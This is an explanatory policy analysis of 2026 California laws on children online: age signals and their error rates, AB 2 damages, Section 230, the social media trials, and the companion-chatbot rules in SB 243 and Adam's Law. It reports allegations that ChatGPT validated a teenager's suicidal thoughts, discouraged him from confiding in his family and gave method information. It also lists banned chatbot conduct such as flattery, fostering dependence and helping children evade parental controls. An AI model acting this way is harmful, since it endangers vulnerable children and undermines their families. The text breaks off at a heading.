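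If a user has never installed the app and opens an account on the website, the platform receives no age signal from the device. It must then use the SB 976 age check or give the user the version without addictive features. The same applies if the user watches without an account, or uses a laptop running Linux, an open-source operating system, and its distributor offers no age signal.

### Other methods and their errors

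A platform without a signal can estimate age from a face, ask for an identity document, or infer age from what the user does.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy cost | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Depends on the user's honesty | Very low | Very easy |
| Device signal | As good as the age entered at set-up | Low, but every app receives it | Easy for anyone who controls the set-up |
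| Facial age estimation | Good for people far from the age limit, poor for those near it | An image of the face | Harder, but an older friend can take the test |
| Identity document | High if it is genuine and belongs to the user | High: usually a name, photograph and birth date | Harder if the service compares the document with a live image |
| Inference from behavior | Varies, and is weakest for new accounts | Little new data, but close analysis of existing data | Possible with a new account |

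Facial age estimation has the clearest published error rates of any method. In comments on the SB 976 rules, EFF (2025) cites ongoing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In these tests, the software often mistakes 17-year-olds for adults, with false positive rates above 40%.

Software that is usually wrong by a year or two will rarely mistake a nine-year-old for a 16-year-old, but it can easily mistake a 15-year-old for one. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve and about two-thirds of its estimates fall within two years of the true age. It would then pass about 40% of people who are six months too young, close to the NIST figure for 17-year-olds. The table applies the same curve to a legal limit of 16. The last column shows the results if the platform requires an estimate of at least 18 as a safety margin.

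| True age | Wrong result if the pass mark is 16 | Wrong result if the pass mark is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 12½ | 4% pass | 0.3% pass |
| 13½ | 11% pass | 1% pass |
| 14½ | 23% pass | 4% pass |
| 15½ | 40% pass | 11% pass |
| 16½ | 40% fail | 77% fail |
| 17½ | 23% fail | 60% fail |
| 20½ | 1% fail | 11% fail |

If there were equal numbers of users at every age and the pass mark were 16, about four in five mistakes would involve people aged 14 to 17. The higher pass mark keeps out most 15-year-olds, but it also rejects most 16- and 17-year-olds. Using the SB 976 adult check for AB 1709 would have much the same effect. Real software won't follow this curve exactly, and its age estimates may tend to be too high or too low.

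Errors can also differ between groups. EFF's comments cite the age assurance trial that Australia's government commissioned before its limit on under-16s took effect. Systems in the trial misjudged whether people with Indigenous or South-East Asian backgrounds were above or below the age limit, and took longer to give them a result. Users in such groups would be more likely to need the appeals that California's proposed rules require.

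A company that checks identity documents doesn't have to guess a user's age, but many 16-year-olds have neither a driver's license nor a passport, and a data breach can expose the documents a company collects. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, the law firm Kelley Drye's guide to AB 1043, cites a breach at the chat service Discord that exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

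Inference works best for long-standing users. Someone who opened an account 12 years ago is very unlikely to be under 16 now, and the platform can work that out without new information. EPIC (2026), which supports the proposed SB 976 rules, wants companies to try the data they already hold before they collect more. That order makes sense for adults with old accounts, but a 16-year-old who joined last week would still have to show her face or a document to prove her age.

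### Objections and replies

EFF (2026) concedes that AB 1043 and AB 1856 don't require companies to verify ages. It argues that the threat of liability will lead them to do so anyway, which would discourage both adults and children from speaking and reading freely online. The signed text of AB 1856 partly addresses this concern by requiring developers to treat the age signal as the main evidence of a user's age and giving them a good-faith defense if the signal is wrong.

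The fear is better founded for AB 1709, whose maximum penalty for negligence is ten times as high. EFF's *Request for veto* (2026) objects that the bill makes platforms verify ages "on pain of liability" without specifying how. The act does name the device signal and then the SB 976 check, but SB 976 lets the company choose the method, and a company worried about penalties may prefer documents to estimates. Whether the Constitution allows the state to require such checks is a separate question for the courts.

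App and platform companies make a similar complaint about privacy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group, argued that overly strict age verification rules "create new privacy risks without meaningfully improving safety". It also warned that the reports companies must publish on how they detect age could be misused. A report that explains which clues a platform looks for could indeed help a teenager avoid them.

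Assemblymember Buffy Wicks presented AB 1043 as the answer to the privacy problem, calling it "scalable" and "privacy-first" in her office's *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025). Her case is good when the alternative is identity checks by each service, because a thief who steals a list of age ranges gets far less than one who steals passport photographs. That advantage disappears when a device sends no signal. The system also reduces privacy in one way, because developers of ordinary apps must request the signal too, so the maker of a calculator app will learn that a phone belongs to a child. The act forbids developers to share that fact for other purposes, but parents can't sue a developer that does.

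Open-source developers objected that AB 1043 applied to anyone who develops, licenses or controls an operating system. That could include volunteers who give their work away and cannot run an age-signal service. Lawmakers moved to exempt them after what EFF called "public outrage". TechSpot's *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law* reported that Linux and other open-source projects are safe for now.

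The open-source exemption appears only in the definition of an operating system provider. The definition of a developer has no equivalent, so someone who offers a free, open-source game through a covered app store apparently still has to request the age signal. A separate change excludes software components that the store doesn't offer as standalone apps. It is unclear whether the exemption covers Android, whose core code is open source but which most phone makers ship with Google's proprietary software. Lawmakers surely didn't mean to exempt Google, and the best argument that they haven't is that Google controls the proprietary part.

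Companies that sell age checks say the signal is too weak. They have a commercial interest in stricter methods, but the flaw they describe is real. Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law* reports that critics argue the system relies heavily on self-declared ages, and the Age Verification Providers Association notes that a new or factory-reset device is "no obstacle at all" to a child who wants an adult signal.

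The association adds that an adult can just as easily set up a device as a child's, get a "13 to 15" signal and use it to approach children while posing as a child. It claims that a platform relying on the signal couldn't detect this. That claim is too strong for established accounts, because a platform with clear evidence that a user is an adult must act on it. But the platform may have no such evidence about a new account, and an app that opens chat rooms only to users with a child's signal would let the adult in.

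## Damages against social media companies that harm children

AB 2 raises the amount that a large social media company must pay when its carelessness injures someone under 18. Unlike the feature ban and the age checks, it sets no rules for feeds or accounts. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Injuries to children* (2026), adds to the state's Civil Code a single section that expires on 1 January 2035.

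### An existing duty with higher damages

California already holds people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through negligence, which is a failure to take the ordinary care that a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances. Families could therefore sue Meta for negligence before AB 2, and many did. AB 2 does not change the duty to take ordinary care. *Injuries to children* (2026), the staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, says the bill creates "no new cause of action, only the potential for greater damages".

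The higher damages apply only to social media platforms with gross revenue of more than $100 million a year. AB 2 uses the state's existing definition of a social media platform, which requires that a substantial function of the service be to let users interact socially, and that users be able to create a profile, build a list of connections and post content for others to see. Offering email or direct messaging isn't enough to qualify. A chatbot that talks only with its user falls outside the definition, so claims against its operator have to rely on other laws. Revenue earned outside California counts toward the threshold, and the biggest companies far exceed it. Meta took in $200.97 billion in 2025, according to the committee.

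Lowenthal, who wrote both AB 2 and AB 1709, had tried a similar bill in 2024. Amendments recorded in the California Legislature's *CA AB3172* limited it to platforms that acted "knowingly and willfully", cut the maximum from $1 million to $250,000, and left enforcement to public prosecutors. That bill died on the Senate floor. AB 2 returned to ordinary negligence and the $1 million maximum. Its opening findings still describe the biggest platforms as "knowingly causing" severe injuries. A company might cite those words to argue for a stricter test, but the section that creates the damages requires only a lack of ordinary care.

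AB 2 doesn't list who may sue. The higher damages apply to an ordinary negligence claim, so the injured person brings the case, normally through a parent or guardian if she is still a child. An adult can also sue over harm she suffered as a minor. Californians usually have two years to sue for a personal injury, and for an injured child that period generally starts when she turns 18. A school district probably can't use the act to recover the cost of extra counselors, because the act compensates for injuries to children.

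### The damages formula

A court must award the larger of two sums:

- $5,000 for each violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per child
- three times the child's actual damages, meaning the harm she proves, expressed in money

The $1 million cap appears only in the first branch, so nothing limits the second. Two invented cases show the difference.

| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
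| Violations | 40 | 300 |
| Actual damages | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $5,000 per violation | $200,000 | $1.5 million, which the cap reduces to $1 million |
| Three times actual damages | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Award | $200,000 | $1.5 million |

If the cap covered both branches, the second child would receive $500,000 less. The first branch reaches its $1 million limit at 200 violations, and the second exceeds that amount once actual damages pass about $333,000. The actual damages of a child with a lasting disability could easily be higher than that, so awards in the worst cases can exceed the $1 million that many reports give as the maximum. The Senate committee's summary is also wrong to give a range of $5,000 to $1 million "per violation", because the amount for each violation is $5,000.

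It is less clear whether a claimant receives these sums on top of ordinary damages. The act makes its remedies "cumulative" to those under other law, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Injuries to children* (2025) describes a platform as "additionally liable". If the sums are added, the first child would get $250,000. But courts generally avoid compensating the same loss twice, and a tripled award normally includes the original loss.

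### What counts as a violation or an injury

AB 2 defines neither word, and damages could vary widely depending on what counts as a violation. Suppose a 13-year-old used an app every day for two years, and a jury finds that three of its features were carelessly designed and harmed her. If each feature is a violation, she gets $15,000 under the first branch. If each day of use is a violation, there are 730 violations and her award reaches the $1 million cap. The company might argue that there was only one violation, because the underlying rule concerns causing an injury and she has only one injury.

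The company's reading seems too narrow. If one injured child always meant one violation, no case could reach the cap, and lawmakers would have had no reason to write it. But if violations are counted by the day or by the notification, the claimant has to show that each one caused injury, and she may struggle to show that the 412th day added any.

The count also affects which cases reach court. AB 2 doesn't make a losing company pay the claimant's legal fees, so lawyers will usually work for a share of the award, and few would sue Google for a share of $5,000.

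"Injury" presumably has its usual meaning in negligence law, which includes physical harm (the Legislature's findings mention deaths) and can include psychiatric illness. A claimant who complains only of time wasted on social media probably has no injury that a court would recognize.

The tripling rule is poorly suited to cases where a child has died, because it multiplies "the child's actual damages", while parents who sue over a death usually claim for their own loss.

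### What a claimant must prove

AB 2 exempts a claimant from proving the size of her loss only under the first branch of the formula. She must still prove carelessness, causation and a real injury.

Causation will usually be the hardest part of a claim to prove. Under California law, the carelessness must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it needn't be the only cause. Depression in teenagers has many causes, and the company will search the claimant's medical records, family life and schooling for others. She must also show that the careless design contributed to her illness, not just that she used the app heavily. If she would have become just as ill with a plain chronological feed, ranking the posts didn't cause her injury.

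The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, told the Senate committee that most experts see no proven causal link between social media and poor mental health in teenagers. It cited a 2023 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found no evidence of widespread health changes. That finding is about teenagers as a whole, but a court considers one user at a time, and a product can badly harm a few users without noticeably changing the average. The company's expert witnesses can still use the weak population evidence to dispute that the product harmed the claimant, so she needs to give the jury some reason to think that she is one of the few.

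The company can also argue that the user was partly at fault. Under the negligence rule, a defendant isn't responsible for the part of an injury that the injured person caused through their own carelessness, so a teenager who lied about her age or got around a time limit might receive less in damages.

A company can be liable under AB 2 even if it didn't know that the user was a child. Its knowledge still matters, because precautions that are reasonable for adults may be inadequate for a 12-year-old. Starting in 2027, devices will send age signals to apps, which will make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know that a user was a child.

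### Section 230, design and content

Many claims against social media companies fail before a jury hears about causation, because Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Congress passed it after a New York judge ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, was the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory message because the company moderated its message boards. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws.

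Plaintiffs can't avoid Section 230 just by calling a claim "negligence." In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received death threats after an anonymous user posted his phone number alongside false claims that he was selling offensive T-shirts. He sued AOL for negligence because it was slow to deal with the posts. A federal appeals court threw out the case, and courts across the country adopted its broad reading of Section 230.

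More recent decisions distinguish between what users post and what the company builds. The leading case in California is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car that had been going 113 miles an hour while they used Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which displayed their speed over a video. The parents of two of them argued that Snap knew the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let them sue. It reasoned that Snap had a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which is different from a publisher's duty to check what it publishes.

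Autoplay fits this reasoning well, because it works the same way whatever the next video contains. So does a 2 a.m. alert, if the complaint is about its timing. A ranked feed is harder to classify, because publishers also choose what to show. The harm may also come from the posts themselves. A girl who developed an eating disorder after watching thousands of dieting clips has to explain why the recommendations, and not just the clips, hurt her.

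Judges have disagreed about these features. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to a website's recommendations and notifications. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the consolidated state cases in Los Angeles, relied on *Lemmon* to allow negligence claims over features that allegedly addict minors regardless of the content. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, allowed some claims, such as those about weak parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred others, including those about endless feeds and engagement-driven recommendations. Whether a claim can proceed may therefore depend on the court as well as the app's design.

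*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is the decision that most helps claimants who sue over feeds. TikTok's software had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died while copying it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect it. California's courts don't have to follow the ruling, which the Senate committee's analysis wrongly attributes to the Ninth Circuit. The ruling also helps companies, because the First Amendment is more likely to protect a feed that counts as the company's own expression.

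AB 2 doesn't change any of this. The committee's staff concluded that, because the act adds no duty, Section 230 doesn't preempt it. In their view, judges will still separate claims about publishing from claims about the company's own negligence, and the act will only change the award in cases that survive. That seems right, but it also limits what AB 2 can achieve, because there are no damages to triple if Section 230 blocks the underlying claim.

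### The 2026 trials

Juries heard several of these theories in 2026. Lawyers call the first cases "bellwethers" because both sides use the results to judge what the rest are worth.

| Claimant and court | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old woman, state court in Los Angeles | Meta and YouTube; Snap and TikTok settled before trial | Jury found negligence on 25 March and awarded $6 million |
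| New Mexico, state court in Santa Fe | Meta | $375 million in civil penalties, then an order for $567 million and changes to the platforms |
| A Kentucky school district, federal court in Oakland | Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok | All four settled before the June trial date |
| 29 states, federal court in Oakland | Meta | Settled on 26 August, in the second week of trial |
| Tennessee, state court in Nashville | Meta | The August settlement halted the trial |

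The Los Angeles case is the closest to what AB 2 covers. The woman said that more than ten years of nonstop use of platforms including Instagram and YouTube had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia (a fixation on supposed flaws in one's appearance), according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Kuhl had ruled that the platforms aren't "products" under product liability law, which left negligence as the main claim available. On 9 June she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, the Senate committee reported, which left an appeal as the companies' next step. AB 2 would have tripled the $6 million to $18 million if all of it was compensation for harm, but wouldn't have tripled any part meant as punishment.

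New Mexico accused Meta of misleading consumers about safety. That isn't a negligence claim, so AB 2 wouldn't apply to a similar case in California. But the result shows how quickly small sums add up. The jury imposed $5,000 per violation, the same figure as in AB 2, so the $375 million total implies 75,000 violations. New Mexico's law had no cap per child.

The school case ended on 21 May, when Meta became the last of the four companies to settle, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said the companies had chosen this case to go first. It listed the next cases as R.K.C., a California state case due in July, and a suit by schools in Tucson, Arizona, due in federal court in January 2027. By late August the four companies still faced more than 3,000 personal injury claims and about 1,300 from school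 districts, Insurance Journal reported.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In the Oakland trial, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that encouraged compulsive use while misleading the public about safety. All 29 states in the case also accused it of violating federal privacy law by collecting data from children under 13. Meta calculated that losing could cost it up to $1.4 trillion. It settled without admitting liability.

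Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, including $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for California, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Many news reports say $18 billion because they include a separate agreement with Texas worth up to $1 billion. Only $12.19 billion of the $17 billion is certain. Meta owes the rest only if Google and TikTok adopt similar limits on teenagers' use and make large payments of their own, as Calvert explains in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Oregon's attorney general was therefore wrong to call the full amount "guaranteed" in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026).

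Reports give different numbers of states because more states joined the settlement than the trial. The 51 attorneys general who signed represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not sign. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on the day the parties filed it.

Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta must also mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and bring in an independent auditor. It must offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalized, but they can keep the personalized one. AB 1709 removes that choice for Californians under 16.

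### Which claims can use AB 2

Families can still sue Meta after the settlement, because the states gave up their own claims but the agreement preserves those of private individuals (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). The settlement may also help some families who sue other companies. Courts often consider what competitors do when deciding what ordinary care requires, and Meta (2026) described the new limits as an "industry standard". A claimant suing TikTok could ask why the company hadn't adopted them.

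The dates in AB 2 are a bigger obstacle. The act excludes any case pending on or before 1 January 2027, so the thousands of existing lawsuits can't benefit from it. It also applies "only prospectively", which most naturally means it covers only carelessness after that date. A teenager injured in 2024 who sues in February 2027 could argue that lawmakers had no need to exclude pending cases if the act already excluded all earlier harm. Her argument has some force, but courts usually want clearer wording before they increase liability for past conduct.

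The act's expiry could cut off later claims too. When a purely statutory remedy is repealed, California courts generally stop awarding it even in pending cases, and AB 2 has no clause preserving the higher damages for those cases. The Los Angeles cases were consolidated in 2022 and reached their first verdict in 2026. At that pace, a child who sues in 2032 might still be waiting for a verdict when the higher damages expire.

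### Whether companies will exclude minors

The companies' main practical objection is that liability on this scale will lead them to remove lawful posts or bar minors. Opponents quoted in the Senate committee's analysis predicted lawsuits over "harmful content" and argued that the bill could make it "practically impossible" to serve children in California. They added that a platform would have to check every user's age, because it can be liable even if it doesn't know a user is a minor. The Chamber of Progress warned that isolated teenagers could lose support they find online.

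The committee's staff replied that AB 2 imposes no new liability and doesn't require platforms to block any content. They knew of no law that allows a company to operate negligently because it isn't confident it can do better. Lowenthal had also disagreed that the bill might lead to more litigation, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Kids Social Media Bill Advances to Full Assembly* (2025).

These replies address the law better than they address the incentives. In KALW's *Bill aims to increase penalties for social media abuse of minors* (2026), Lowenthal defends the bill by arguing that companies "will change their design when it hurts them in the wallet". To avoid those losses, a company could redesign its feed, but it could also drop the users who create the risk.

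Removing more posts would help a company little, because Section 230 already protects it from most claims over posts. Excluding minors is a more realistic response, particularly for a service that earns little from them. Instagram and TikTok would lose much more by doing so, because today's teenagers are their future adult users. More than 60% of American teenagers use each service, according to survey figures in the committee's analysis.

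The financial pressure may also be weaker than either side suggests. At its 2025 rate, Meta takes in $1 million in less than three minutes, so a single capped award would have little effect on its finances. A thousand of them would cost it about two days' revenue. The pressure therefore depends largely on how many claimants can prove causation and how courts count violations. Banning minors doesn't guarantee safety from lawsuits either, because a 12-year-old who gets past a careless age check can still sue.

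## Rules for companion chatbots and the moratorium on chatbot toys

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, regulates how companion chatbots treat anyone under 18 and lets injured children sue the operator. It covers chatbots that talk only with their user, which AB 2 doesn't cover. SB 867 takes chatbot toys off the market until 2031. Both laws build on SB 243, the companion chatbot law that Newsom signed in October 2025.

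### SB 243 and the bill Newsom vetoed

Most of SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. The signed text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), requires an operator to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. The operator must also maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. These duties protect adults as well as children.

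If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Chats shorter than three hours don't require a reminder, even if the minor has one every night. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop the chatbot from telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

Starting on 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. That date applies only to the reports, although *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) gives it for the whole law.

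AB 1064, the stricter bill of 2025, would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) lists, among other things, encouraging self-harm, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, engaging in sexual conversation and flattering a child at the expense of the facts. Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but vetoed the bill because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to work with lawmakers on another bill in 2026.

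His objection had a technical basis. A language model can give a different reply each time, and a developer can make a harmful reply rare but can't rule it out. The bill's opponents, led by CCIA, gave the example of a chatbot that offers weight-loss tips to a user who hasn't mentioned having an eating disorder. A company would have to show that its product couldn't foreseeably do anything on the bill's list, though supporters could answer that the list was short and confined to the worst behavior.

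Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of behavior, compared with six in AB 1064. But it only requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them, so one bad reply doesn't by itself put a company in breach.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

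The family alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company never cut off the conversations, although it blocks requests for copyrighted material. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers say they will prove OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for profit.

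OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. In a court filing summarized in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

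Both sides rely on the chat logs, so the dispute is mainly about how the conversations affected Adam. No court had decided that by August 2026. In January, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, an early step. Some news accounts nevertheless present the allegations as fact. CalMatters, for example, writes that Adam died "after receiving tips from ChatGPT".

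Both accounts can be true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. If OpenAI's count is right, the hotline referral that SB 243 requires would have added little, because ChatGPT was already making such referrals. Adam's Law addresses more of the family's complaint, since it also covers the chatbot's other replies.

After Newsom signed the law, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

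### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The central test, whether a system can meet a user's social needs, includes showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition leaves out three kinds of product:

- bots that people use only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical help
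- bots in video games that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses

Adam's Law also exempts chatbots that universities offer only for educational settings and ones that employers offer only to staff.

The law probably covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, although ChatGPT isn't on the list by name. The signed definition doesn't mention marketing, and the productivity exception applies only to a bot with no other use, while people use ChatGPT for company as well as for essays. The law is also named after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, so it would be odd to exclude it. A company might still argue that its assistant is a productivity tool. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary gave that argument some support in June 2026, when its analysis of an earlier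 version described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and friendship.

Turning off a chatbot's memory, as the act generally requires for children, probably doesn't take the product outside the act. A company could also argue that a chatbot without memory can't sustain a relationship, but a system that can remember is still capable of sustaining one when the setting is off, and parents must be able to turn the setting on. It is harder to decide whether the act covers products such as coding assistants, which can chat about a user's breakup but which hardly anyone uses that way.

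### Before a chatbot reaches children

Most of the safety duties begin on 1 July 2027. From that date, the signed text on GovBuddy requires an operator to assess risks before it releases a new chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. The assessment must cover foreseeable physical and financial harm to children, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must explain how it tested for each harm and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

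A chatbot already available on that date needs no assessment until the operator makes an update that materially changes what it does or how well it does it. AI companies replace their models often, so few chatbots will stay exempt for long. An operator may use one assessment for a group of comparable chatbots.

The act doesn't require the operator to publish the assessment, but parents can read a "child safety policy" on the operator's website that describes at a high level how the chatbot prevents harm and responds when it detects any.

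A company that excludes users under 18 avoids nearly all of these rules. It must still check ages and publish a general description of how it does so, but the rules on risk assessments, time limits and audits don't apply to it. AB 1709 gives social media platforms a similar choice. A small company with few young users may well prefer to exclude them.

### Limits on what a chatbot may tell a child

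Operators must tell every child user, in language suited to a child, that they are talking to an AI system, and must repeat the notice periodically during long conversations. SB 243 set a maximum interval of three hours. Adam's Law sets no maximum, so the attorney general or a court may have to decide how often operators must repeat the notice.

The list of 14 behaviors includes obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, and sexual material involving a child. Much of the rest concerns emotional dependence. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

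- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to understand the child through a special relationship
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going
- discouraging the child from telling a professional or a suitable adult about a health or safety concern
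- helping the child hide use or get around parental controls

Some of these are easy to test. A company can run thousands of simulated conversations and count how often the chatbot claims to have feelings. "Encouraging reliance" is much harder to define. Suppose a 13-year-old writes that her best friend has stopped speaking to her. A kind reply might encourage her to come back to the chatbot tomorrow, but a cold one might leave her feeling worse. The act leaves room for the kind reply if the chatbot also points her toward a person she trusts. Engineers will still have to decide when comforting her becomes encouraging reliance, and they may well make the chatbot colder to be safe.

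The act also forbids chatbots from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, including mental health problems, unless federal law regulates the product as a medical device. Chatbots can still give age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

An operator may not target advertising at a child based on what she reveals about herself in conversation. It may show her a labeled advertisement that matches her interest in a product, if she expressed that interest during the session and the operator doesn't use the information to build a profile. It may not sell a child's personal information at all.

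### Time limits and what parents can change

The act sets defaults for children. Only a parent can change them, and only after linking an account to the child's.

| Setting | Default under 18 | What a linked parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | One hour | Change the limit |
| Total time each day | Two hours | Change the limit |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 | Turn it on |
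| Push notifications | Off | Turn them on |
| Access to the chatbot | On | Turn it off if the child is under 16 |

The act appears to make an exception for 16- and 17-year-olds, letting an operator turn on memory by default if it has effective controls, such as preventing the chatbot from bringing up earlier conversations about risky subjects. These teenagers can also reopen a saved conversation, which the act doesn't count as memory as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The act has no such rule for users under 16, so a 15-year-old who wants to continue Monday's chemistry chat on Tuesday may need a parent to turn memory on.

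The act stops guaranteeing parents an off switch when the child turns 16, but they can still adjust the time limits. The act sets no minimum limit, so it is unclear whether a parent could set a 17-year-old's limit to zero minutes.

The daily limit applies separately to each operator and covers all the companion chatbots that operator controls, so a teenager could spend two hours a day with chatbots from each of four companies.

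### An evening with the chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old in Stockton opens a chatbot at 7 p.m. in October 2027. The operator knows her age range from her phone, and her mother has linked an account but has not changed the default settings. The chatbot tells her it is AI. It does not remember the argument with her father that she described the day before, so she explains it again.

The session ends at 8 p.m. The act doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session begins, and this operator has chosen ten minutes. A company that chose one minute could claim to comply, although a court might ask whether the first session had really ended.

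She returns at 8:10. At 8:50 she writes that she doesn't want to be alive. The operator must now refer her clearly to a crisis service. If it goes further and determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- alert her mother as soon as practicable, unless the alert would itself risk serious harm to the girl, and tell the girl that it is doing so
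- give her a quick way to connect directly to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent service

CalMatters reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the signed text lets them connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. If the child has no linked parent account, the crisis line is the only option.

At 9:10 she reaches her two-hour limit for the day. The act makes no exception for a conversation about suicide, so read strictly, it requires the chatbot to stop in the middle of one. A careful operator would keep the crisis link on the screen after the chat closes, which the time limit allows. The operator might also be able to let the chatbot respond for a few more minutes as part of its crisis protocol, but lawmakers should have settled this in the text.

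If the operator learns that the child has seriously harmed herself or died because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, even if it chose the crisis line earlier. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which may matter to families like the Raines, whose case depends on chat records.

### How well chatbots recognize a crisis

The duty to alert a parent or offer a direct line begins only when the operator "determines" that the threat is credible and imminent, so it will apply less often to a company with poor detection software. Neither act sets a minimum detection rate. The company would still have to maintain a crisis protocol, and SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filters won't be enough.

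Published tests from 2025 suggest that chatbots handle short, explicit messages best. In a RAND study that August, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they handled intermediate-risk questions inconsistently. The study asked each question separately, so it didn't test long conversations. Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested longer conversations that autumn and found that leading chatbots missed warning signs that emerged gradually.

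On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, Bloomberg Law reports. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Two months later it reported that an updated model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and estimated reliability above 95% in long conversations. These results come from the company's own tests of models it has since replaced, but they show that the weakness was partly fixable.

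The one-hour session limit may also help by cutting off some of the longest exchanges. It still allows long ones, though, since a fast typist can send well over 100 messages in an hour.

The Raine complaint points to a different failure. If its figure of 377 flagged messages is right, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the danger, but the company had no process for acting on those flags. Better detection would not have fixed that, but requiring operators to act on what they find might have.

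### False alarms

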